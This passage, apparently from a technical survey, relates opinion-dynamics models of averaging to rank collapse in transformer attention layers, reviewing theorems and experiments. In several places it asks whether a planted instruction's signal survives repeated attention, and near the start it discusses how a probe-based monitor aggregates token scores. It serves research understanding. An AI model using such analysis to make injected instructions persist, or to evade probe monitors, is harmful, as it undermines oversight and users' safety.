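Taking the maximum makes a false alarm more likely as the number of alarms grows. If each of a hundred alarms independently has a 1% chance of sounding falsely on a given night, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. With a 0.1% chance each, this falls to about 10%. The maximum works when each alarm's chance of sounding falsely is small compared with one over the number of alarms, so a building with more alarms needs more reliable ones. The same choice arises when a monitor combines a probe's scores over many tokens.

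### When the errors are not independent

The thermometers' mean is accurate only because their errors are independent. Suppose instead that every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, perhaps because the sun shines on the whole wall. The variance of the agreed value becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_\infty)=\sigma^2\Big[\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_i s_i^2\Big].$$

The second term goes to zero as the largest influence does, but the first remains. With $\rho=0.2$ and equal influences, the average of a hundred thermometers is only as accurate as the average of 4.8 independent ones, and adding more thermometers can never make it more accurate than the average of five. A group can therefore meet Golub and Jackson's condition on influence and still fail to agree on the true value.

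Averaging preserves whatever the agents have in common, whether it is a fact or an error. If $m$ agents hold 1 and the rest hold 0, the agreed value is the sum of the $m$ agents' influences. A fact that spreads to many agents before the averaging starts is therefore much more likely to survive.

### When most agents have no opinion

In many real cases, most people start with no opinion on a subject, such as a new loan scheme, until a neighbour mentions it. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) extends the DeGroot model to this situation. Only a few agents, the seeds, start with a signal. In each round, every agent takes the unweighted mean of its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions, ignoring anyone who has none. An agent with no opinion therefore fully adopts the first one it hears.

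If there is only one seed, its opinion reaches everyone undiluted, however large the group.

With several seeds, the opinions first spread and then mix. Each seed's signal passes to the agents nearest to it, and averaging begins where agents reached by different seeds are connected. A seed's final influence is roughly the share of all connections that belong to agents that received its signal first. With $k$ seeds, the variance of the agreed value lies between $\sigma^2/k$, when the seeds have equal influence, and $\sigma^2$, when one seed has all the influence.

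Banerjee and colleagues construct a network that approaches the second extreme even though no agent has more than three neighbours. A branching tree sits inside a very large ring, and evenly spaced spokes join the tree's outermost agents to the ring. If everyone started with a signal, the group would be wise. But if only a few randomly placed seeds have one, almost all of them land on the ring, which contains nearly all the agents. The opinion of the seed closest to a spoke reaches the tree first, then crosses it and spreads out along every other spoke before the other seeds' opinions have travelled far.

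The size of the lead depends on the number of levels in the tree. With 20 levels, neighbouring spokes are about 3,300 agents apart, but an opinion can travel from the ring end of one spoke to that of any other in at most 42 steps. As the network grows, the expected influence of the leading seed tends to 1, which Banerjee and colleagues call a belief dictatorship. That seed leads because it is closer to a spoke than the other seeds are, and it need not be better informed or more popular.

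Real networks are less extreme. Banerjee and colleagues simulated the process on the advice networks of 75 villages in Karnataka, India, with an average of 216 households each. When they placed between 2 and 30 seeds at random, the agreed value was, on average, as variable as if 22.4% of the signals had been thrown away. When they confined 20 seeds to three small regions of each network, the loss rose to 34.4%.

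Clustering wastes signals because seeds in the middle of a cluster have no uninformed neighbours to influence. In an example with 300 agents in a circle, eight seeds sat in two clusters. Three held 1 and five held 0, so the mean signal was 0.375, but the group settled on 0.97 because the two seeds with uninformed neighbours both held 1.

In a transformer, a token whose value vector contributes nothing still takes up attention weight. It therefore dilutes the other tokens, like an agent with an opinion of 0 and unlike an agent with no opinion, who would be left out of the average. A head can nearly remove this dilution only by giving the token a very low score.

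### Counting the same source twice

The DeGroot rule is sensible for one round. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is an average that weights each opinion in proportion to its precision (one divided by the variance of its error). By the second round, the agents' opinions already incorporate other agents' opinions from the first, but the agents still treat them as independent evidence. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this failure to account for repetition "persuasion bias".

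French's three people show the effect. Suppose their measurements are equally accurate. After one round, the middle person has weighted all three measurements equally, which gives the best possible estimate, with a variance of $0.333\sigma^2$. In the next round, the middle person hears from both ends, whose opinions now include the middle person's own measurement. The weights become 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18, and the variance rises to $0.352\sigma^2$. It settles at $0.347\sigma^2$. The people at the ends gain from the later rounds, because after the first they have only two of the three measurements.

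The middle person ends with an influence of 3/7 despite having no better information than the others. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that influence depends on connections as well as accuracy. Golub and Jackson note that, for a group of fixed size, the agreed value makes the best use of the information only if the weights satisfy an exact balance. Their theorem requires only that every influence become small as the group grows, so the influences need not be equal.

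Experiments in *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) suggest that when people communicate repeatedly through a network, their influence depends on listening to many others as well as on being listened to.

DeMarzo and colleagues also show that persuasion bias makes opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left-right spectrum. Agents use the same weights for every issue, so the slowest-shrinking pattern of disagreement, described in the previous section, is also the same for every issue. Once only that pattern is left, the differences between agents' opinion vectors all lie along one direction.

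### Agents who speak in order

Repetition does more damage when agents speak one after another. Dasaratha and He (2020), in *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, consider agents who decide in turn which of two equally likely answers is true. Each agent receives a private signal, sees the beliefs of earlier agents and acts once. The agents naively assume that each earlier belief rests only on its holder's private signal.

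It is convenient to measure beliefs in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add. Let $p_i$ be the log odds from agent $i$'s private signal and $\ell_i$ the agent's final log odds. If everyone gives each predecessor the same weight $q$, between 0 and 1, then

$$\ell_i=p_i+q\sum_{j<i}\ell_j.$$

With $q=1$, the first four agents have

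$$\ell_1=p_1,\quad \ell_2=p_2+p_1,\quad \ell_3=p_3+p_2+2p_1,\quad \ell_4=p_4+p_3+2p_2+4p_1.$$

The fourth agent counts the first signal four times, once for each path: directly, through agent 2, through agent 3, and through agent 2 and then agent 3. Each new agent doubles the number of paths back to the first signal.

Dasaratha and He define an agent's influence on a later agent as its share of these weighted paths. For uniform weights, agent $i$'s influence on every later agent is $q/(1+q)^i$. With $q=1$, the first signal makes up half of the total, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. As the line grows, the sum of the squared influences approaches $q/(q+2)$, so the final belief is only as accurate as one based on $(q+2)/q$ independent signals, or three when $q=1$.

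Agents who listen less to others are right more often in the long run. Suppose an agent relying only on its private signal would be wrong 31% of the time. By Dasaratha and He's formula, a long line of agents with $q=1$ becomes convinced of the wrong answer 19% of the time, and one with $q=1/4$ only 7%. In both cases the agents end up almost certain, whether or not they are right.

As in Golub and Jackson's theorem, the group learns the truth only if every agent's influence on later agents tends to zero. But here the group almost never learns the truth. Learning fails whenever all but finitely many agents give their predecessors a total weight of at least $1+\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. If the weight on a predecessor $d$ places back is $\delta^d$, the group learns the truth only when $\delta$ is exactly 1/2, which gives all private signals equal weight. Above 1/2, early agents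 keep too much influence, and below it, too little information accumulates.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dasaratha and He (2017) tested the prediction about listening less. They arranged people in lines of 40 and gave each person either a 25% or a 75% chance of seeing each earlier guess. The last eight people in each line guessed correctly more often than people who saw no other guesses, by 12.6% when the chance was 25% and by 5.7% when it was 75%.

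The weights in this model don't have to sum to 1, so a signal's contribution to later beliefs can grow even as its share shrinks. With $q=1$, the second agent's signal counts twice in the fourth agent's log odds and four times in the fifth's. In the DeGroot model under a causal mask, by contrast, the second agent's contribution itself shrinks towards zero.

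## What has been proved about stacked attention

The DeGroot theorems take the weights as given. In a transformer, the tokens determine the weights and each layer then changes the tokens, so a proof of rank collapse has to account for how both change together. Mathematicians have proved rank collapse only for simplified layers. Some proofs leave out the residual connection, while others keep it but treat depth as continuous and restrict the value matrix.

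### Attention with nothing else in the layer

Dong and colleagues analysed a stack of attention layers without residual connections or MLPs, in which every token sees every other. They wrote each token as $x_i=\bar x+u_i$, where $\bar x$ is the same for all tokens and $u_i$ is what sets token $i$ apart. Let $D_L$ be the overall size of the $u_i$ after $L$ layers. Their theorem is

$$D_L\le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,D_0^{\,3^L},\qquad c=\frac{4bH}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

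where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $b$ limits the size of the learned matrices in each head.

For a single layer, the bound is $D_1\le c\,D_0^3$. With $c=0.5$ and a starting distance of 1, it falls to 0.5, 0.06, 0.0001 and $10^{-12}$ over four layers. If each layer halved the distance instead, it would be 0.06 after the fourth.

The cube comes from the way tokens set their own weights. Writing $M$ for $W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$, the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ is

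$$x_iMx_j^\top=\bar xM\bar x^\top+u_iM\bar x^\top+\bar xMu_j^\top+u_iMu_j^\top.$$

The first two terms are the same for every $j$, so they add a constant to all of a token's scores, which does not change the softmax. The third is the same for every $i$, so only the last term can make two tokens distribute their attention differently, and it is a product of two differences. If the differences are about 0.1 and $M$ is of ordinary size, the weights of any two tokens differ by only about 0.01. The layer applies these weights to tokens that are only 0.1 apart, so the new tokens differ by about 0.001. In the terms used earlier for changing weights, the overlap between any two agents approaches 1 as their opinions approach each other.

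Repeated attention can bring two tokens together quickly or very slowly, depending on where they start. In a simple example, each token has one coordinate, the two are at $a$ and $-a$, and each token's query, key and value all equal its coordinate. One layer moves the first token to $a\tanh(a^2)$, which is close to $a^3$ when $a$ is small. If it starts at 1, four layers move it to 0.76, 0.40, 0.06 and then 0.0002. If it starts at 3, each token initially gives the other a weight of only about 0.000000015, and the two need close to a million layers to meet.

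The theorem has a similar limitation. Its bound shrinks only if the starting distance $D_0$ is below $1/\sqrt c$, which is 1.41 for $c=0.5$. If $D_0$ is 2, the bound rises to 4 and then to 32, so it is uninformative. This distance also tends to grow with the number of tokens, so the condition is harder to meet for long prompts.

Using several heads doesn't change the conclusion. Dong and colleagues expanded the network's output into a sum over paths, each of which passes through one head per layer. Each path mixes the tokens by a product of row-stochastic matrices. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but each path collapses doubly exponentially, so the sum still collapses.

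Dong and colleagues then tested BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. With the residual connections removed, the token representations in all three models rapidly converged, both before and after training. This suggests that tokens tend to collapse even when they start much further apart than the theorem covers. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to help, but the researchers caution against concluding much from this, because without residual connections a trained MLP receives inputs quite unlike those it was trained on.

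### Masks and the minimum weight

The cubic speed-up depends on every token attending to every other. Under a causal mask, even identical tokens have different attention weights, because the second averages over two tokens and the third over three. If the value matrix leaves tokens unchanged, the second token's distance from the first roughly halves in each layer once they are close, so convergence is only exponential.

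*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proved collapse for a much wider class of masks. The proof covers one head per layer, again without residual connections or MLPs. It requires that every token attend to itself and that at least one token reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens over several layers. This is nearly the condition that Proskurnikov and Tempo give for opinions whose weights change.

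That theorem on opinions also needed a minimum weight, which softmax alone does not provide. Wu and colleagues obtained one by assuming that the query and key matrices stay bounded across layers, and that the product of the value matrices does too. The tokens and their scores then stay bounded, so every permitted weight is at least some $\varepsilon>0$. The distance from agreement after $L$ layers satisfies

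$$D_L\le C\,(1-\varepsilon^{r})^{L/r},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $r$ is the number of steps from the central token to the token furthest from it.

Under a causal mask, $r=1$ because every token attends to the first. If each of 128 tokens attends only to itself and the one before it, $r=127$. Content from the first token then needs 127 layers to reach the last, so a shallower stack generally cannot make all the tokens alike. Wu and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens, using BERT reduced to its attention layers. The tokens converged exponentially under all four masks they tried, but more slowly when attention was local. A local mask therefore keeps a rare signal distinct for longer but also delays its arrival at the last token.

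The guaranteed rate of convergence can be extremely slow. The logit spread is the gap between a token's largest and smallest attention scores before softmax. With 100 visible tokens and a spread of 10, the smallest attention weight can be about 0.0000005. Even with $r=1$, the bound then takes 1.5 million layers to halve. The theorem establishes the limit that the tokens converge to, but a model with 96 layers may end long before they reach it.

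Collapse also does not necessarily destroy a rare signal. Under the theorem, the tokens become equal, but they could all contain the planted instruction. Whether the signal survives depends on how much the instruction's tokens influence the common vector. Under a causal mask, they have no influence in the limit unless one of them is the first token in the sequence. With full attention, their influence depends on the weights in every layer, and tokens that receive high attention scores could have a large share.

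### Tokens as particles on a sphere

A second line of work keeps the residual connection. Since a layer adds an update to each token's old vector, we can imagine replacing one large addition with many small ones, so that the tokens move continuously. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens as particles and the layer number as time. Normalisation holds each particle on a sphere of radius 1. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices all leave their inputs unchanged, and token $i$ moves according to

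$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_m\rangle}}.$$

Here $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ is the dot product, and $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the update that would change the token's length. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply attention concentrates on similar tokens. One layer corresponds to roughly one unit of time.

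Geshkovski and colleagues proved that randomly placed tokens all merge into one point if the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are tokens. Rigollet reports later proofs that require only three or more coordinates and hold for any $\beta\ge0$. They show that the tokens merge from every starting arrangement except a set with probability zero. The argument uses an energy, the sum of $e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}$ over all pairs, which never decreases as the tokens move. At every equilibrium where the tokens have not all merged, the energy can still rise in some direction, so the tokens almost never settle there.

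Sharper attention (larger $\beta$) delays the merger. Suppose 32 tokens start at right angles to one another. The dot product between any two first rises at a rate of $2/(e^\beta+31)$, according to a formula in Rigollet's survey. This rate is 0.06 per unit of time for $\beta=1$, but 0.00025 for $\beta=9$. Once the tokens are close, the remaining gap shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ for any $\beta$.

Something similar happens in ALBERT, which uses the same weights in all its layers, as the simplified model does. Geshkovski and colleagues passed a Wikipedia paragraph through a 24-layer version and found that the dot products between tokens moved towards 1 with depth. They moved closer to 1 when the model ran for 48 layers. This example illustrates the effect, but a single paragraph can't show how general it is.

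Without normalisation, a few tokens can come to dominate attention. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) proved this in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* for tokens with one coordinate, a positive value weight and a positive product of the query and key weights. In the limit, all tokens, with at most one exception, attend only to tokens in a set of at most three. These are typically the largest and smallest tokens. A positive query gives its highest score to the largest key, and the extreme tokens keep growing in magnitude, so their advantage grows too.

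A rare signal carried by an extreme token could therefore gain influence as depth increases, contrary to the simple averaging picture. But the theorem about leaders covers only one dimension and relies on unlimited growth, which normalisation prevents. In higher dimensions, simulations suggest that suitably rescaled tokens gather at the corners of a convex shape whose position depends on the starting tokens.

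### Groups that outlast the model

Simulated tokens rarely go straight to a single point. They first form several groups, which can remain apart for a very long time. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that this happens when the tokens start in narrow, well-separated groups and $\beta$ is large enough. Let $\delta$ measure the width of the groups, and let $\alpha$ be the largest dot product between tokens in different groups, after allowing each group to spread slightly. Each group tightens, and the groups stay apart for a time of at least

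$$\frac{\delta}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

The theorem applies to a thousand tokens in groups at right angles to one another when every token is within about 2.6 degrees of its group's centre and $\beta$ exceeds 25. At $\beta=30$, it guarantees that the groups stay separate for more than 200,000 units of time. Separation can also last a long time in less extreme conditions. In a simulation with five tokens on a circle and $\beta=4$, two groups had formed by about time 9 and were still separate at about time 356, though they later merged.

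A group may consist of one token, which is the case that matters most here. Suppose 99,999 tokens point in the same direction and one token carrying a signal is at right angles to them. With $\beta=20$, the lone token gives the others a combined weight of about 0.0002 and takes roughly 240 units of time to join them. With $\beta=15$, it joins them within a handful of layers, and with $\beta=25$ it takes about 29,000.

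At $\beta=20$, each of the other tokens gives the lone token a weight of only about $2\times10^{-14}$. The signal therefore stays intact at its own position but is practically absent everywhere else, as in the bounded confidence model when a dissenter is just out of range. A probe that reads the lone token would detect a signal that predictions made from other tokens would not reflect.

This isolation follows from scoring tokens by similarity. Trained heads don't have to score tokens this way, so a later layer could still retrieve the signal from a separate group until that group merges with another.

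Distinctive signals last longest. According to Rigollet, when $\beta$, the sharpness of attention, is very large, the two closest groups merge while the others stay still, and then the process repeats. Rigollet also reports an analysis in which the number of early groups grows in proportion to $\sqrt\beta$, so doubling the number of groups requires quadrupling $\beta$.

### The first token and the value matrix

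With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, proved that if the value matrix leaves tokens unchanged, all tokens converge to the first token's starting position from almost any starting arrangement. This holds for any query and key matrices that are the same in every layer. The three-agent causal example gave the same result, but with weights that didn't depend on the tokens.

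Karagodin and colleagues also found long-lived groups here, in a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with $\beta=64$. Seven groups had formed by time 150 and barely moved until at least time 500. A token that starts far from every earlier token stays almost still, and later tokens can gather around it. The evidence that such tokens start the lasting groups is mostly numerical. If this pattern holds more widely, an instruction unlike anything before it could become the centre of its own group, but it would mainly attract tokens already similar to it.

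Other value matrices change where the tokens end up. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling it usually turns the vector towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that, when the eigenvalues are positive and distinct, every token ends up pointing in this direction or the opposite one. When the largest eigenvalue is negative, the tokens in their simulations repel one another and stay spread out. They found attention heads of this kind in a trained ALBERT model.

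In *The asymptotic behavior of attention in transformers*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2024) proved some of this behavior and removed some earlier restrictions. Their theorem on convergence to the first token allows several heads, and query and key matrices that change with depth. They also considered one head with a fixed, symmetric value matrix whose largest eigenvalue is positive and not repeated. They proved that all tokens then converge to a unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue if they all start in the hemisphere centered on it.

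This kind of agreement has no counterpart in the DeGroot model. What the tokens converge to depends on the learned weights, apart from a choice between two opposite directions, and not on any token's content. In the limit, the content of both a planted instruction and the document around it is lost.

The condition that all tokens start on the required side is demanding. If 200 tokens pointed in random directions, the probability of meeting it would be $2^{-200}$. Real token vectors often share a general direction, so they are more likely to meet it than random ones. If the value matrix changes with depth, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues prove only that the tokens end up within some distance of the moving eigenvector, and the guarantee weakens as the eigenvector moves faster.

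The theorems keep different parts of a real layer:

| Theorem | Tokens visible | Residual connection | Value matrix | Heads | Where tokens converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | All | No | Bounded | Several | One common vector |
| Wu and colleagues | Any pattern in which one token reaches all | No | Bounded products | One | One common vector |
| Rigollet's survey | All | Yes | Identity | One | One common point |
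| Karagodin and colleagues | Earlier ones | Yes | Identity | One | The first token's start |
| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues | Earlier ones | Yes | Identity | Several | The first token's start |
| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues | Earlier ones | Yes | Fixed and symmetric | One | The leading eigenvector |

None of these results covers a layer with both a residual connection and an MLP. The four that keep the residual connection also assume continuous movement, whereas a real layer takes a single step, which may be large.

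### Running a trained model in a loop

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues tested whether complete models also converge by running GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-Neo 2.7B (32 layers) far beyond their normal depth. After each full pass, they fed the vectors from the final normalisation back into the first layer. They used 100 prompts, each of 200 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and measured how far the tokens' directions were from that of the first token.

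The average distance approached zero in both models, with or without the MLPs. Including the MLPs sped up convergence in GPT-2 XL and slowed it in GPT-Neo. The tokens also converged with random weights, even when every pass used new ones, but more slowly than with the trained weights. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues conclude that convergence comes from the architecture and not from a particular choice of weights.

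The runs with new random weights address one objection, that repeating any fixed map can drive its inputs together. But a 48-layer model looped twice differs from a trained 96-layer model. Its first layer learned to process word vectors, but on the second pass it receives vectors that the last layer prepared for predicting the next token. Training also adjusted the weights only for a single pass, so GPT-2 XL was never trained to keep tokens apart on a second one. If merging tokens made a deeper model's predictions worse, training would push its weights away from merging.

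In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a single layer to move two points along two circular arcs, always giving it the correct current positions. The layer learned each step almost perfectly. But when they repeatedly fed its own outputs back in, a version with 32 dimensions and neither an MLP nor a residual connection drew the two points together. With 128 dimensions, the effect was hardly visible.

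The looping results also concern differences between tokens within one prompt. A planted instruction would be erased if the prompt converged to the same vector with or without it, and the results do not establish whether this happens.

In their 2026 review, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues infer from the comparison with consensus algorithms that large language models "exhibit consensus". The theorems and looping runs support this as a claim about the limit of great depth, but they don't establish that a trained model reaches agreement within its own layers.

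Convergence may not be the only long-run behaviour either. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) studies chaotic motion in attention. In a chaotic system, small differences between starting points grow, so a faint signal could become stronger with depth. *Random Quadratic Form with random forcing* (2026) concerns noise that causes synchronisation, but noise can also prevent it. Rigollet describes a version of the particle model that adds random disturbances to the tokens' motion. For very many tokens on a circle with $\beta=0$, an even spread is the only steady state until the noise falls below a definite threshold, where clustering becomes possible.

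## Why trained transformers do not reach full agreement

The argument that repeated averaging brings a transformer's tokens to agreement needs four premises:

1. Each layer replaces every token with an average.
2. The layer averages the tokens as they stand.
3. Nothing between one average and the next creates new differences.
4. The model has enough layers for the differences to disappear.

A standard transformer layer violates the first three premises, and whether the fourth holds depends on how fast the tokens converge. The argument for agreement therefore doesn't apply, but the tokens may still converge for another reason, as they do in some layers that violate the first two premises.

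### Paths around attention

The first premise fails because of the residual connection, which keeps the old token. Dong and colleagues extended their sum over paths to cover this case. Take two layers with one head each and no MLPs. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the attention matrices, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the value matrices combined with the heads' output matrices. The network's output is

$$X+A_1XV_1+A_2XV_2+A_2A_1XV_1V_2.$$

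The first term skips both layers, so it leaves the tokens unchanged. The next two each average the tokens once, and the last averages them twice. Without residual connections, only the last term would remain.

A transformer with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads. A model with six layers of two heads has 729 paths in total. One skips every layer, 12 use a single head, and 64 go through a head in all six layers. Without residual connections, the model would have only those 64.

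Because skip connections let tokens bypass every attention layer, no general theorem can show that tokens always collapse. If every value matrix is zero, for example, the tokens never move. Dong and colleagues proved that infinitely many settings of the weights leave the tokens at least as far apart as they began, at any depth. This result does not establish whether training finds such weights.

Researchers trained six-layer models on three small tasks to see which paths a trained model relies on. The models had to memorise random binary labels for the tokens of 500 sentences, sort eight letters, or identify which of ten points lie on their convex hull. After training, the researchers measured accuracy again using only the summed output of randomly chosen paths of one length. Paths through a single head scored above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the convex hull. Long paths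 did little better than guessing, and the path that skips every layer contained nothing useful about the tasks.

A rare signal that takes a one-head path is averaged only once. If a single head puts half its attention weight on a planted instruction, half of the instruction's signal can reach the last token in one step, no matter how much the longer paths dilute it.

However, the tasks and models were small. The paths also depend on one another, because a later layer computes its attention weights from tokens that all the earlier paths have changed. The attention weights in a one-head path through the sixth layer may therefore depend on the first five layers, so the model isn't really a collection of independent shallow networks.

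### Keeping the current opinion

A residual connection does not prevent agreement by itself. If the value matrix leaves tokens unchanged, the layer computes

$$X+AX=2\cdot\tfrac12(I+A)X.$$

The residual connection turns $A$ into $I+A$, which is twice $\tfrac12(I+A)$. The factor of 2 affects all tokens alike, and normalisation removes it. The rows of $\tfrac12(I+A)$ sum to 1, so this is the DeGroot model with agents who each put at least half their weight on their own current opinion. They still reach agreement, but more slowly. If $A$ alone leaves a tenth of the disagreement after each round, adding the residual connection leaves 0.55 of it. After 32 layers, about $5\times10^{-9}$ of the original disagreement remains.

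Counting paths leads to the same conclusion. With this value matrix, every path has equal weight, and the path that leaves the input unchanged is one of $2^{32}$ through 32 single-head layers. A typical path passes through 16 heads.

A residual connection carries forward only the latest version of a token, whereas the Friedkin–Johnsen model mixes the original opinion back in at every step. In this example, the original token's share halves in every layer. Short paths dominate only if attention's updates are small compared with the tokens or point in other directions. If the value matrix multiplied every token by 0.05, the untouched input would make up 21% of the total after 32 layers, and the average path would pass through 1.5 heads.

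### How the value matrix treats differences

The value matrix can also make attention push tokens apart. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analysed a layer with a residual connection but no normalisation or MLP, and kept its attention matrix and weights the same at every depth. As in the DeGroot model, we can write the starting tokens as a sum of patterns. Each pattern now combines an eigenvector of the attention matrix, which describes how the pattern is spread over the tokens, with an eigenvector of the value matrix, which gives its direction in the vector space. If the two eigenvalues are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_V$, each layer multiplies the pattern by

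$$1+\lambda_V\lambda_A.$$

Agreement has $\lambda_A=1$. The other patterns are differences between tokens, each with $\lambda_A$ between −1 and 1. As depth grows, the pattern whose factor is largest in absolute value dominates.

Suppose two tokens each give 0.55 of their attention to themselves and 0.45 to the other. The attention eigenvalues are then 1 and 0.1. Let the tokens start at 1 and 0. With $\lambda_V=0.5$, one layer moves them to 1.275 and 0.225. Their mean grows by half but the gap grows by only 5%, so the gap shrinks to 0.7 times its former size relative to the mean. With $\lambda_V=-0.5$, the tokens move to 0.725 and −0.225. The gap shrinks by 5% but the mean halves, so the gap becomes 1.9 times as large relative to the mean.

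| Value eigenvalue | Agreement multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Relative difference per layer | After 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.00001 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.005 | 0.957 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 800 million |

A head with a negative value eigenvalue subtracts the average, which removes what the tokens have in common faster than it removes their differences.

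Dovonon and colleagues proved that tokens converge to a common direction despite the residual connection if all the value eigenvalues are positive, but not if all of them lie between −1 and 0. With a mixture, the outcome depends on which component of the token representations grows fastest. In a model with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5, the tokens would still converge, because the 0.5 eigenvalue makes the component they share grow by a factor of 1.5 per layer, faster than any other component.

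Avoiding agreement doesn't necessarily preserve a rare signal. When a single pattern of difference dominates, every token becomes a multiple of one vector, so the tokens still have rank one. After normalisation, each token points in one of two opposite directions. The attention matrix determines which tokens share a direction, and the value matrix determines the two directions. An instruction's content would therefore be lost in the limit, even though the tokens never agree.

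Dovonon and colleagues also trained models whose value matrices were restricted to eigenvalues of one sign. In a small image model trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset, negative eigenvalues made the tokens less alike on all three of their measures, and positive ones made them more alike. The effects were weaker on ImageNet, a larger image dataset, and on text, where they depended on the measure. One possible reason is that normalisation layers multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, and in a model that normalises before attention, negative weights can reverse the effect of the eigenvalues' sign.

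### What the MLP can add

The MLP between rounds of attention can enlarge differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues included this in their bound by multiplying the constant $c$ by the largest factor the MLP can stretch a difference by. In the earlier example with $c=0.5$, an MLP that stretches differences up to fourfold raises the constant to 2, so the bound guarantees collapse only when the starting distance is below 0.71, compared with 1.41 before.

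An MLP applies the same function to every token, so it can amplify a small difference between tokens but cannot restore one that has disappeared. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0,\,100(x-0.5))$ turns inputs of 0.495 and 0.505 into 0 and 0.5, but if both inputs are 0.5, both outputs are 0.

An MLP can also create new directions. Suppose three tokens lie on a line at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the MLP adds $\max(0,\,x-1)$ to the second coordinate, where $x$ is the first. The third token moves to (2, 1), and the tokens now span a plane.

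Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that this is the MLP's essential role and that residual connections are enough to prevent collapse. A value matrix can also move a vector outside the span of the original token vectors (the set of all their weighted sums), so Cirrincione goes too far in claiming that no stack of attention layers can do this. Cirrincione's own proof about residual connections uses such a matrix. But with the attention weights held fixed, attention is linear in the tokens, so it cannot apply a threshold like the one in the example.

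Cirrincione also ran BERT on Wikipedia text with and without its residual connections. In the intact model, the matrix of token vectors started with rank 64 and still had an average rank of 63.7 after 12 layers. Without residual connections, the rank fell to 1 by the sixth layer, even though the MLPs were still in place. The test doesn't establish that residual connections alone would keep the rank high, because the intact model also had MLPs. Dong and colleagues gave the same caution about their own version of the test.

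The accompanying theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It covers attention with a residual connection, for "almost every" input that lacks full rank. But the set of all such inputs has probability zero, so the theorem as stated would hold even if every one of them were an exception.

### The dispute over normalisation

Dong and colleagues also argued that layer normalisation plays no role in collapse. They wrote its rescaling as a matrix that multiplies the matrix of tokens from the right, which cannot raise its rank, and merged it with the value matrix. Wu and colleagues found an error in this argument. Layer normalisation rescales each token by its own factor, and because each token is a row, these factors have to multiply from the left, where they cannot merge with the value matrix.

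Wu and colleagues then constructed a case in which normalisation keeps two tokens apart without a residual connection or an MLP. Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, and the second gives equal weight to both. In one version, the value matrix turns $(a,b)$ into $(a,\,2a+b)$. The first token starts at $(0,1)$ and stays there, and the second starts at $(-0.5,\,-0.866)$, 150 degrees away. The second token's average is $(-0.25,\,0.067)$. The value matrix turns this into $(-0.25,\,-0.433)$, which points in the second token's original direction but is half as long. Normalisation restores its length, so the second token also stays where it started.

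Without normalisation, the shortened second token would contribute less to the next average and would move towards the first token. After ten layers it would be at about $(-0.0005,\,0.988)$, very close to the first.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for suitable weights, normalised tokens under a causal mask have resting arrangements of every possible rank. They also proved that there is a set of starting inputs, with positive probability, that never converge to rank one. Other weights still lead to collapse. The tokens converge to a single point if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors and no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart. In simulations, only a fairly small range of starting points led to the higher-rank arrangements.

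Cirrincione's rank-neutrality result is that, under mild conditions, a single normalisation step does not change the number of independent directions in which tokens differ. This does not contradict Wu and colleagues, who studied what happens over many layers. In the two-token example, the tokens differ along exactly one direction in every layer, with or without normalisation. Normalisation still determines whether they stay 150 degrees apart or nearly coincide, because it changes the tokens' lengths and so the next average.

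Exact rank therefore does not measure how close tokens are. BERT's 64 tokens could have a rank of 64 and still be almost identical.

### How alike tokens are in trained models

The runs that looped GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo far beyond their normal depth ended in agreement. Trained models usually remain far from agreement within their normal depth.

Wu and colleagues ran their Wikipedia excerpts through trained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The token vectors kept full rank in all four, and their smallest singular value stayed well above zero, so the full rank was not an artefact of tiny differences. But the vectors crowded into a narrow region as depth increased. They measured this with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after rescaling each to length 1.

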